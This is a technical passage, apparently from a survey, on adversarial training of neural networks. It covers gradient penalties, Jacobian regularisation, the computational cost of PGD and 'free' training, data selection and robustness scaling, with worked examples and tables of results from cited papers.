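When Sinha and colleagues' price γ applies to half the squared Euclidean distance, the best move is δ = g/γ, to first order. This move raises the loss by ‖g‖₂²/γ, but half of that gain goes on the distance penalty. The objective is therefore

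L(x) + ‖g‖₂²/(2γ)

The weight update holds the moved input constant, so it follows the gradient of the objective in which ‖g‖₂² has coefficient 1/(2γ). The factor of 2 is easy to miss because the loss on the moved input rises by ‖g‖₂²/γ. The DataGrad calculation gives the same result with α = 1/γ.

Finlay and Oberman also account for curvature. If C bounds how fast the input gradient changes and γ is greater than C, the penalised maximum is at most L(x) + ‖g‖₂²/(2(γ − C)). In the logistic example with γ = 4, the first-order formula gives 0.358, the true maximum is 0.375, and the bound gives 0.379.

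A fixed budget and a distance penalty also weight the training inputs differently. The gradient at (3, 1) is about 40 times smaller than at (1, 1). The resulting gradient penalty is also about 40 times smaller under a fixed budget, but about 1,600 times smaller under a distance penalty, because it then depends on the square of the gradient norm. Training with a distance penalty therefore concentrates much more on the inputs to which the model is most sensitive.

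### Why random noise has a weaker effect

If a developer instead adds random noise with a mean of zero, g · δ averages to zero. The first-order term therefore disappears, and the remaining effect on the average loss is of order ε².

In the logistic example, randomly moving each input up or down by 0.25 gives one of the four corners of the permitted square. The losses at these corners are 0.160, 0.252, 0.387 and 0.576. Their average is 0.344, only 0.030 above the clean loss, while the loss at the worst corner is 0.263 above it. This gap between random and worst-case changes is much larger for images, which have thousands of inputs.

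Training with random noise also reduces sensitivity. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues contrast their result with Bishop's 1995 proof that training with random noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises squared derivatives. For a squared-error loss and an output close to its target, the penalty is approximately the variance of the noise times the squared norm of the output's gradient. Halving the size of the noise therefore cuts this penalty to a quarter, while halving the adversarial budget only halves the penalty from adversarial training.

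### Why this is not weight decay

Weight decay also discourages sensitivity. In logistic regression it looks similar to adversarial training, because both objectives contain ‖w‖₁:

adversarial training: log(1 + e^(−(margin − ε‖w‖₁)))

L1 weight decay: log(1 + e^(−margin)) + λ‖w‖₁

In adversarial training, ‖w‖₁ is inside the loss, so its influence depends on the input, whereas weight decay applies the same penalty for every input. The derivative of the loss with respect to ε‖w‖₁ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class after the worst-case perturbation of the input. This probability is 0.438 for the input (1, 1) and 0.014 for (3, 1), which the model classifies with a large margin.

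Multiplying all the weights by ten shows more clearly how adversarial training differs from weight decay. For the input (1, 1), the margin rises to 10 and ε‖w‖₁ rises to 7.5, so the worst-case margin rises from 0.25 to 2.5. The adversarial loss therefore falls from 0.576 to 0.079, whereas a weight decay term of 0.1‖w‖₁ would rise from 0.3 to 3. Adversarial training can thus favour larger weights if the model classifies the worst-case inputs correctly.

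A penalty on the gradient of the score, rather than the loss, does not fade in this way. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a penalty to analyze max-norm adversarial training. The paper shows that for a linear classifier the penalty reduces to ‖w‖₁, as in weight decay, because the score's gradient is w for every input.

Developers can also combine weight penalties with adversarial training. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) analyses this combination for linear models with many inputs and finds that the best penalty often uses the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. As the perturbation budget grows, the best choice shifts smoothly from the Euclidean norm of the weights to the sum of their absolute values.

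The size of each layer's weights is a poor guide to a deep network's sensitivity. The product of the layers' largest amplifications is an upper limit on that sensitivity, but the network reaches it only if each layer's most amplified output points in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, therefore argue that constraining every layer restricts a network more than robustness requires, and that weight decay does not generally make networks robust. In MNIST experiments, Ororbia and colleagues found that DataGrad did better than ordinary weight penalties on both clean and adversarial images.

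### Small gradients without robustness

The tenfold increase in the weights also shows a weakness of gradient penalties. It leaves the decision boundary and the model's answers unchanged, but the norm of the input gradient at (1, 1) falls from 0.807 to 0.0014 because the loss is almost flat when the model is very confident. The first-order formula now gives a worst-case loss of 0.0004, which is about 200 times too low.

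This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which gradients become small without making the network harder to fool. Finlay and Oberman avoid the problem in their theoretical bound by using a different loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This loss is negative when the answer is correct and reaches zero at the decision boundary. They show that no perturbation smaller than ε can change a correct answer if

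(distance of the loss below zero − first-order error) / ‖gradient‖* ≥ ε

A robust network therefore needs a large gap in the loss and a small first-order error as well as a small gradient. For the logistic model, the first-order error of this loss is zero, and the bound is 1/3 with the original weights. Making the weights ten times larger gives 10/30, so the bound doesn't change. It equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

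ReLU networks can also fail because the loss can rise steeply just beyond the next kink, even when the gradient at the training input is small. Finlay and Oberman therefore tested their networks with both PGD and attacks that don't rely on local gradients.

### Repeated steps and the Jacobian

A network with several classes has several outputs, called logits, which it converts into probabilities. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the inputs. For a small perturbation δ, the logits change by approximately Jδ. An operator norm of J is the size of the largest change Jδ that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. If both sizes are Euclidean norms, the operator norm is the largest singular value of J.

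The power method finds this value by repeatedly passing a vector forwards through J and back through its transpose, then rescaling the result to length 1. If J doubles the first of two inputs and leaves the second unchanged, a starting direction of (0.6, 0.8) gives an amplification of 1.44. One round changes the direction to (0.95, 0.32) and raises the amplification to 1.92, and the next raises it to 1.99. The maximum is 2, in the direction (1, 0).

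PGD also passes information forwards and backwards through the network at every step. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that the two procedures coincide under these conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are.
- The whole budget around each training input lies within one linear piece of the network.
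- The search maximises a norm of the difference between the clean and perturbed logits, and training adds this quantity to the ordinary loss.
- The norm for the perturbation and the norm for the logits are each the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean norm or the max norm.
- The step size of the search tends to infinity.

Within one linear piece, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. The largest change within the budget ε is therefore ε times the operator norm of J, and adversarial training penalises that norm. The theorem's limit on the step size concerns the search for the perturbation that causes this largest change. After a very large step and a projection, only the new direction remains, as in the power method. The theorem equates these two iterative procedures but does not guarantee that they find the true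 maximum. Computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard for some pairs of norms, including a max-norm budget with a Euclidean norm on the logits.

Standard adversarial training meets few of these conditions. It takes finite steps, its budgets usually extend across many linear pieces, and it uses the cross-entropy loss. The change of loss matters because the input gradient of the cross-entropy is

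g = Jᵀ(p − y)

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The search starts in the direction that p − y selects, which may not be the direction that J amplifies most. If the network is confident and correct, p − y is close to zero, so g is small even when J is large. A norm of the change in logits takes no account of the label, so it also penalises changes that would make the right answer more certain.

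*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) proves that the adversarial cross-entropy loss is at most the clean loss, plus the first-order effect of the change in logits, plus a quarter of the squared Euclidean norm of that change. In the logistic example, with the score split equally between two logits, this gives 0.313 + 0.202 + 0.070 = 0.585, slightly above the true adversarial loss of 0.576. Keeping the logits stable therefore limits the adversarial loss, but it is not the same objective as minimizing that loss.

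*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) also uses a Jacobian penalty in place of the adversarial loss. It leaves the penalty's strength adjustable because the first-order bound is imprecise.

### Measured sensitivity

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested their approximation by training many small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All had the same design, with six convolutional layers and ReLUs. They trained some with a penalty on ‖g‖₁ or ‖g‖₂ and others with half-clean adversarial training or seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. They then tested the networks with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255.

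Each gradient penalty gave almost the same gradient norm, accuracy and vulnerability to attack as the matching form of half-clean adversarial training as the strength of training varied. Across all the methods, networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable. PGD gave no better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the one-step methods or the penalties. These results are good evidence for the first-order approximation, but only for attacks much smaller than the usual 8/255.

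Penalising ‖g‖₁ also lowered ‖g‖₂, and vice versa, because the two norms were almost proportional across the networks. The gains carried over only partly to new images. As training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images, so measurements on training data can understate sensitivity on new images.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that, with standard methods for setting the initial weights, a network's vulnerability to max-norm attacks at the start of training grows with √n, where n is the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to n, but these methods make the weights smaller as n grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same √n growth after training when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually removed it.

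Roth and colleagues trained seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and measured all the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, instead of a single gradient, for 200 test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training greatly reduced the singular values, and so did a direct penalty on the largest singular value at each training image. Networks trained in these two ways were equally robust across a range of attack strengths. A penalty on the largest singular value of each weight matrix had almost no effect on the Jacobian and gave little robustness, even though its strength was set to give the same clean accuracy. This comparison supports the distinction between adversarial training and weight decay.

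The experiments also suggest that the theorem is useful beyond a single linear piece. Adversarially trained networks stayed nearly linear for perturbations up to the size used in training, so the Jacobian at the original image still described their behavior well. Training enlarged the linear pieces around real images but not around random points far from the data.

Roth and colleagues conclude that one-step training and input-gradient penalties cannot protect adequately against iterative attacks, because one backward pass rarely finds the direction the network amplifies most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found no such disadvantage. The size of the attack probably explains much of the disagreement, since Roth and colleagues used attacks large enough to fool the ordinary network on almost every image.

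Finlay and Oberman tested small and large attacks on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNeXt network with ReLUs and counted an image as misclassified if any of four attacks succeeded within the stated distance.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% |
| PGD-7, budget 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% |
| PGD-7, budget 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% |
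| Penalty on ‖g‖₁² | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |

The penalty came within two percentage points of the better adversarially trained network at 2/255 but was almost 13 points behind at 8/255, as one would expect from a method that uses only the slope at the original image.

They also applied a penalty on ‖g‖₂² to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. To avoid double backpropagation, they estimated the gradient norm from the change in loss after a small step along the gradient. The stronger of two penalties cut the error at 2/255 from 90.21% to 52.79%, counting an answer as wrong if the correct class was not among the network's top five. It also raised the average Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial example that the attacks found from 0.55 to 1.75. At 8/255 the error was still 95.93%. Training took 33.87 hours instead of 20.30. They did not have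 time to train a network adversarially on ImageNet for comparison, so these results show only an improvement over ordinary training.

### Gradient penalties on newer architectures

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made that comparison on ImageNet in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, starting with published networks. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, the average ‖g‖₁ was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37.42 after adversarial training. For a ResNet-50, the averages were 3,013 after ordinary training and 56.82 after adversarial training. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average was 10.96 on images where a ten-step attack failed and 75.90 on images where it succeeded.

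They then trained a Swin-B with a penalty on ‖g‖₁, using only unaltered images, and compared it with a network trained on PGD-3 inputs with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

| Training of Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

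The penalty achieved about 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at 4/255 and took 63% as long per batch. The gap in robust accuracy again grew with the size of the attack. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The result depends heavily on the activation function. Swin-B uses GeLU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in this function. With ReLUs, the penalised network reached 6.82% robust accuracy, compared with 31.60% for adversarial training. With GeLUs, the figures were 30.00% and 32.64%. They attribute the failure to the kinks in the ReLU. The input gradient jumps at these kinks, so gradient descent on a penalty that contains it may not work. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it needs only ordinary weight gradients at the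 altered inputs.

Finlay and Oberman got useful results from ReLU networks, but robustness on ImageNet was weaker, and they used a finite step instead of an exact derivative. That step also penalises some of the curvature around the image, which may help. The evidence therefore supports a close match between exact gradient penalties and adversarial training for smooth networks and small to moderate budgets, but not for ReLU networks at the same penalty strength.

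Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two Swin-B networks with similar accuracy, one adversarially trained and the other their most robust penalised network. The adversarially trained network was more robust, although its average gradient was slightly higher. It also had more gradient values very close to zero, and much larger gradients on images that it misclassified. Average sensitivity therefore does not fully determine robustness. The direction of the gradient seems to matter as well, because a network they trained to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising the size of the gradients, reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255.

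*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) builds on the theorem of Roth and colleagues by penalising an estimate of one of the Jacobian's operator norms. The penalty improved a wide residual network's accuracy on clean inputs and under FGSM and PGD attacks, on both CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

Johnson and Rim's algorithm finds directions in which a ReLU network amplifies changes, then penalises changes in the output along them, all without using input gradients. It finds these directions from the pattern of active and inactive units, which determines the local linear map and can be read from an ordinary forward pass. To check that the directions matter, Johnson and Rim removed them from successful attacks on an MNIST network. The attack success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas it fell only to 25.42% when they removed the same number of random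 directions.

The penalised networks were as robust as networks trained with PGD-3 for perturbations up to 2% of the image's Euclidean norm, and as robust as those trained with PGD-40 up to 1.2%. For larger perturbations, adversarial training did better, because PGD can follow the loss from one linear piece to the next, while the penalty depends only on the piece around the original image.

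## What harder inputs do to training speed

Training speed can mean the amount of computation in each weight update, the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy, or the amount of data needed. Moving inputs along their gradients increases the computation in each update and usually the number of updates needed, but it gives the network robustness that ordinary training does not. Choosing hard examples from real data is a different technique, and it can reduce the number of updates if the examples are learnable and correctly labeled.

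### The cost of each weight update

An ordinary weight update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the weight gradient. Each input step in PGD-K also takes one forward and one backward pass, because the algorithm must recompute the input gradient at the new point. K input steps and one weight update therefore take K + 1 pairs of passes. So Shafahi and colleagues estimate that PGD-K training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is 8 times as much for seven steps and 11 times as much for ten.

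This rule slightly overstates the cost. An ordinary backward pass computes the gradient of each layer's weights as well as carrying the gradient back to the layer before, and the two tasks take similar amounts of computation. An input step can skip the weight gradients. If a forward pass costs 1 unit, an ordinary backward pass costs about 2 and an input-only backward pass about 1. An ordinary update then costs 3 units and a PGD-K update costs 2K + 3, so the ratio is

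(2K + 3) / 3

By this count, an adversarial update takes 5.7 times the compute of an ordinary update with seven attack steps and 7.7 times with ten. Bartoldson and colleagues count the same way for ten-step training with TRADES, a loss that compares the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. The extra passes on clean inputs bring the total to 27 units, or 9 times the compute of an ordinary update.

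Measured training times fall between the two estimates. Shafahi and colleagues found that training with PGD-7 took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 times as long on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of input steps and tested them all against PGD-20:

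| Input steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.18% | 22.3% | 435 minutes |
| 3 | 89.95% | 41.38% | 785 minutes |
| 5 | 85.24% | 43.55% | 1,140 minutes |
| 10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 minutes |

Each additional step added about 177 minutes, and about 258 minutes did not depend on the number of steps. One input step therefore took 69% as long as the rest of the update, close to the two thirds that the formula predicts.

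The benefit of extra steps falls quickly. Going from one step to three raised robust accuracy by 19 percentage points and took 350 more minutes, while going from five to ten raised it by only 3.5 points and took 887 more minutes. Besides the weak search, catastrophic overfitting may also contribute to the low accuracy at one step. Single-step training is prone to this sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, which Lin (2025) still describes as an obstacle in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*.

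Developers can also save time by perturbing fewer inputs. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) runs PGD on only some of the images in each minibatch, the group of inputs the network processes in one update. On CIFAR-10 this cut training time by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, although the paper describes the reduction as nearly twofold.

### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues avoid separate passes for the input steps by using both gradients from each backward pass. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation δ of zero. It then takes a minibatch and repeats the following steps m times:

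1. Add δ to the images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Keep both the weight gradient, averaged over the minibatch, and the input gradient for each image.
3. Update the weights by subtracting the learning rate times the weight gradient.
4. Update the perturbation by adding ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ.
5. Clip δ so that every pixel's total change stays between −ε and ε.

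The algorithm then keeps δ as the starting perturbation for the next minibatch. It also divides the number of passes through the dataset by m, so the total number of weight updates is the same as in ordinary training.

This method updates the weights alongside every input step, whereas PGD training keeps them fixed until the last input step is done. The input gradient in step 4 also comes from the weights before the update in step 3, so the perturbation is one update out of date when the network next trains on it. This matters little if one update barely changes the network. The mismatch is larger at the start of each new minibatch, when the network trains on images carrying a perturbation made for different images.

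The search is also coarse. Each step is as large as the whole budget, so after clipping, a pixel with a nonzero gradient at every step can only have changed by −ε, 0 or ε. Even so, the networks were about as robust as one trained with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 minutes |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 minutes |
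| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 minutes |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 minutes |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 minutes |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 minutes |

With m = 8, the algorithm took about a seventh as long as PGD-7 training. On CIFAR-100, it took 780 minutes and reached 25.88% robust accuracy, compared with 5,157 minutes and 22.76% for PGD-7. Shafahi and colleagues also used it to train an ImageNet network to 40% accuracy against PGD attacks in about two days on four GPUs. Two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs for robust training on ImageNet.

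Replaying the same images could itself harm a network, because the network goes longer without seeing the rest of the data. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replaying unaltered images. Clean accuracy fell as the number of replays, m, rose, but at m = 16 it was still above the PGD-7 network's 87.25%.

"Free" refers only to the computation in each update. The network with m = 8 made as many weight updates as the ordinary network, but its clean accuracy was 9 points lower.

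### Why robust training takes more updates

Zheng and colleagues also timed the weight updates separately from input generation. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 55 minutes. Ten-step adversarial training took 214 minutes for weight updates and 1,813 minutes for generating the inputs. If each weight update took about the same time as in ordinary training, adversarial training used roughly four times as many updates. On MNIST, the weight updates took 210 seconds, compared with 39.7 in ordinary training, and the whole run took almost 100 times as long. These figures depend on the training schedules used, which may not have been the shortest possible.

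Goodfellow and colleagues already saw slow progress in their MNIST experiments. Adding FGSM inputs lowered the clean test error of a network with 240 units per layer from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer. With ordinary training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%, so the extra units helped only with adversarial training.

The larger network's error on clean validation images levelled off and then improved very slowly. The usual rule was to stop after 100 passes through the data without improvement, but the error on adversarial validation images was still changing, so Goodfellow and colleagues used that error to decide when to stop. They then retrained the network on all 60,000 training images five times, with different random seeds, and the average error on clean images was 0.782%. Training on harder inputs improved the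 final result on clean images but required a larger network and longer training.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation for the slow progress. They illustrate it with a model that has one weight and one input, equal to 1. With the signs arranged as in the earlier logistic regression example, so that a positive weight w gives the right answer, the worst-case loss is

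log(1 + e^(−(w − ε|w|)))

Networks usually start with weights close to zero, so the slope of the loss there determines how quickly training gets going. The slopes on either side of zero are as follows:

| Budget ε | Slope just below w = 0 | Slope just above w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.2 | −1.1 | +0.1 |

Training has to move w above zero. A budget of 0.6 cuts the slope there from 0.5 to 0.2, so the first steps are less than half as long. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can change the input from 1 to −0.2, so the loss rises on both sides of zero. The best weight is then zero, which gives the same output for every input. Similarly, Liu and colleagues prove that for linear models with three or more classes, setting all the weights to zero minimises the worst-case loss once the budget is large enough.

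The table also shows a kink at w = 0, where the slope jumps by ε. In a deep network, such jumps occur where a tiny change in the weights causes the worst perturbation to switch to a very different one. Gradient descent works best when the gradient changes gradually. If the loss is smooth, the weight gradient in ordinary training tends to zero as the network converges. Liu and colleagues show that this guarantee fails in adversarial training, and that their upper bound on the remaining gradient grows with the perturbation budget.

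Their experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 agree with this account. During the first 2,000 updates, networks trained with larger budgets had smaller gradients, stayed closer to their initial weights and reduced their training error more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, the pattern reversed. The gradient was almost zero after ordinary training but remained large with a large budget, so the weights kept moving instead of settling.

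Liu and colleagues tested whether changes in the perturbations were responsible by shifting the trained weights slightly in opposite directions and comparing the perturbations that PGD found. Shifts along the direction in which the loss curved most sharply made the perturbations much less alike, while shifts in a random direction hardly changed the perturbations.

Larger networks may also cope better because wide layers are less likely to become entirely inactive. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input is unaffected by perturbations, so adversarial training tends to favour such "dead" units. If every unit in a layer dies, the network gives a constant output and the layers before it stop learning. This is more likely when the perturbation budget is large.

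Starting with easier inputs helps. Liu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget gradually from zero to its target, which added no computation. On MNIST with a target of 0.4, a linear increase lowered the error under PGD from 8.58% to 6.69% and the clean error from 1.56% to 1.06%. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the error under PGD fell from 55.00% to 53.46%. Warming up the learning rate instead did not bring similar benefits.

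*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with ordinary training alone, so it generates no adversarial inputs in the early passes through the data. The method reduced total training computation by 8–25% and gave similar or better robustness. Hard inputs therefore seem least useful at the beginning, before the network has learned to classify the easy ones.

### More efficient than random noise

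Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless say that adversarial training lets a network "train more efficiently". They are comparing it with training on random noise with the same size limit, which could in principle also teach the network to ignore small changes. In their control experiments, training on noise left the error on FGSM inputs above 86%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

In a linear model with n equal-sized weights, FGSM shifts the score by n times the effect of changing one input, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by √n times that effect. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the FGSM shift is therefore about 28 times larger.

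"More efficient" here means that training on adversarial inputs gives much more robustness than training on random ones. The control experiments compare the errors of finished networks, not the number of updates each needed, so they don't suggest that adversarial training reaches a given clean accuracy sooner. The slow validation progress in the same experiments suggests that it takes longer.

### Choosing hard examples from real data

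Hard example mining, which selects existing inputs instead of altering them, can speed up ordinary learning, since a network learns little from images it already classifies confidently. But an input can also have a high loss because its label is wrong, the image is ambiguous, or it is unlike anything the network will see in use.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, propose a way to separate these cases. Their method, RHO-LOSS, draws ten times as many examples as it needs and trains on the tenth with the highest scores. The score is

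loss under the current network − loss under a small model trained on separate data

The small model's loss estimates how much of the difficulty will remain after training. Suppose a mislabelled photograph has a loss of 4 under the current network and 3.8 under the small model, while a correctly labelled one has losses of 1.5 and 0.3. Selecting by the current network's loss alone would choose the mislabelled photograph. RHO-LOSS subtracts the small model's loss, which gives the mislabelled photograph a score of 0.2 and the correctly labelled one a score of 1.2, so it selects the correctly labelled one.

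Mindermann and colleagues compared this with random selection and with selection by loss alone. In two of the tests they deliberately gave 10% of the images random labels. The final accuracies were as follows:

| Training data | Random selection | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy labels | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
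| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |

Choosing the training examples with the highest loss can fail when some labels are wrong, as many are in Clothing-1M, a collection of more than a million clothing photographs from the web. On clean CIFAR-10, the method improved the result, but a small share of wrong labels ruined it. The method also did badly on clean CIFAR-100, so label noise is not the only problem. In a separate test where some classes were deliberately made rare, it chose more images from the rare classes than random selection did, although those classes mattered less for test accuracy.

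On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of random selection in 18 times fewer updates, averaged over several network designs. It used only 2.7 times less computation, including the training of the small model. Scoring an example takes a forward pass, which requires about a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring ten candidates for every one selected adds about 3.3 times the computation of the training itself. As with PGD, finding harder inputs can take more computation than learning from them, but here the reduction in updates more than made up for it.

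Gradient-generated inputs only partly fit this pattern. Their labels are usually as reliable as those of the originals, and a large enough network can learn many of them. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that such inputs are unlikely to occur naturally. Training on them therefore devotes effort to unusual cases, much like the rare classes above, if the goal is accuracy on ordinary photographs, but those cases are the relevant ones if the goal is accuracy under attack. This probably explains much of why the same procedure looks efficient when measured by accuracy under attack and slow when measured by ordinary accuracy.

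More recent work on selecting training data also favours intermediate difficulty. *Learning What Matters* (2025) selects training examples for a model that handles images and text. The gains were limited on easy tasks, where the model was already close to its best. They were also smaller on hard tasks such as reading charts, for which the training data contained few suitable examples.

*Beyond Solvability* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model is rewarded for good answers to tasks. It scores each task by multiplying the room for improvement (1 minus the average early reward) by the increase in reward during training, counting any decline as zero. A task with an early reward of 0.2 and an increase of 0.2 scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A task whose reward stays at zero has the most room for improvement but scores zero. Using both factors worked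 better than using either alone.

### Data and compute at larger scales

Gradient steps create new inputs without new photographs, but they do not remove the need for data. According to Liu and colleagues, the gap between training and test performance is much larger in adversarial training than in ordinary training, and more data narrows it. This overfitting helps explain why the most robust networks were trained on so many images.

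CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The network with which Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy in 2024 trained on 500 million images from image generators, mixed with the originals at a ratio of seven to one. To find out how best to spend a given amount of computation, they trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

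where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and B and E depend on the quality of the images. With high-quality images, the best N grows as the 0.48 power of the computation and the best D as the 0.52 power. Ten times as much computation should therefore go into a network about 3 times larger and about 3.3 times as many images. With the lowest-quality images, a different fitting method favoured putting much more of the extra computation into the network, because additional poor images helped less.

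According to the formula, the previous best network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights beat it by about one percentage point with the same training computation. The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had likewise found, in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, that extra computation improved adversarial training less than ordinary training. These estimates describe the methods of 2023 and 2024, and a more efficient algorithm would change them.

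In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on adversarial training of text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The adversarial training computation needed to bring the attacks' success rate below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of the number of weights (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. Pretraining computation grows faster than this, so adversarial training would become a smaller share of the total as models grow. Canale cautions that the training recipe varied with model size and that the result is not evidence about current frontier models.

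Canale's finding is compatible with the CIFAR-10 studies. Canale holds the target fixed while the model grows, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues study how far more computation can raise robustness. The last few percentage points of robustness require the most computation.

The amount of computation required still affects how developers train large vision models. *Generalist++* (2025) used three PGD steps on ImageNet instead of ten, but doubled the number of passes through the data to make sure training converged. By the count of forward and backward passes above, three steps take 3 times as much computation as ordinary training, and ten take 7.7 times as much. Doubling the passes through the data raises the three-step figure to 6 times, which cancels most of the reduction.

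Many developers start with CLIP, a model that learned from the web to match images with captions, and adapt it with a short period of adversarial training rather than train a robust network from scratch. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), adversarial training of a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU. A larger version took about six days on four A100s, or about 576 GPU-hours.

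Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained CLIP adversarially from the start on the web-scale DataComp-1B collection. They note that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more computation, and they limited the added computation by beginning with small images and few steps. They used two PGD steps on images 112 pixels wide, then three at 224 pixels and four at 336. Their model classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly under attacks of 4/255, compared with 42.5% for the best of the adapted models they tested. The two models had almost the same clean accuracy. Part of the gain may come from the new model's larger size and higher image resolution.

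## When one gradient step is not the worst case

FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget in one step, following a gradient measured at the original input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that this is guaranteed to find the worst input if the loss is linear within the budget, meaning that the gradient is the same everywhere in it. Because FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, it is also exact under the slightly weaker condition that the derivatives may change in size but never in sign. This is why it was exact for logistic regression, even though that loss is curved. In a deep network, the derivatives can change sign within the budget, which breaks both conditions.

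### Curvature and overshooting

Let p be the sign of the input gradient g, and let α be the size of the step. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2) · pᵀHp

The first-order term makes adversarial training act like a gradient penalty. In the second-order term, H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs, and pᵀHp measures how the loss curves along the step. If pᵀHp is negative, the loss rises at first, peaks at a step size of ‖g‖₁/(−pᵀHp), and then falls. A step more than twice that size leaves the loss lower than at the start.

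Suppose an input is a single number, the budget is 0.5, and changing the input by δ gives a loss of 1 + 0.8δ − 2δ². The slope at the original input is 0.8 and the second derivative is −4, so the loss peaks at δ = 0.8/4 = 0.2.

| Change δ | First-order prediction | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.90 |

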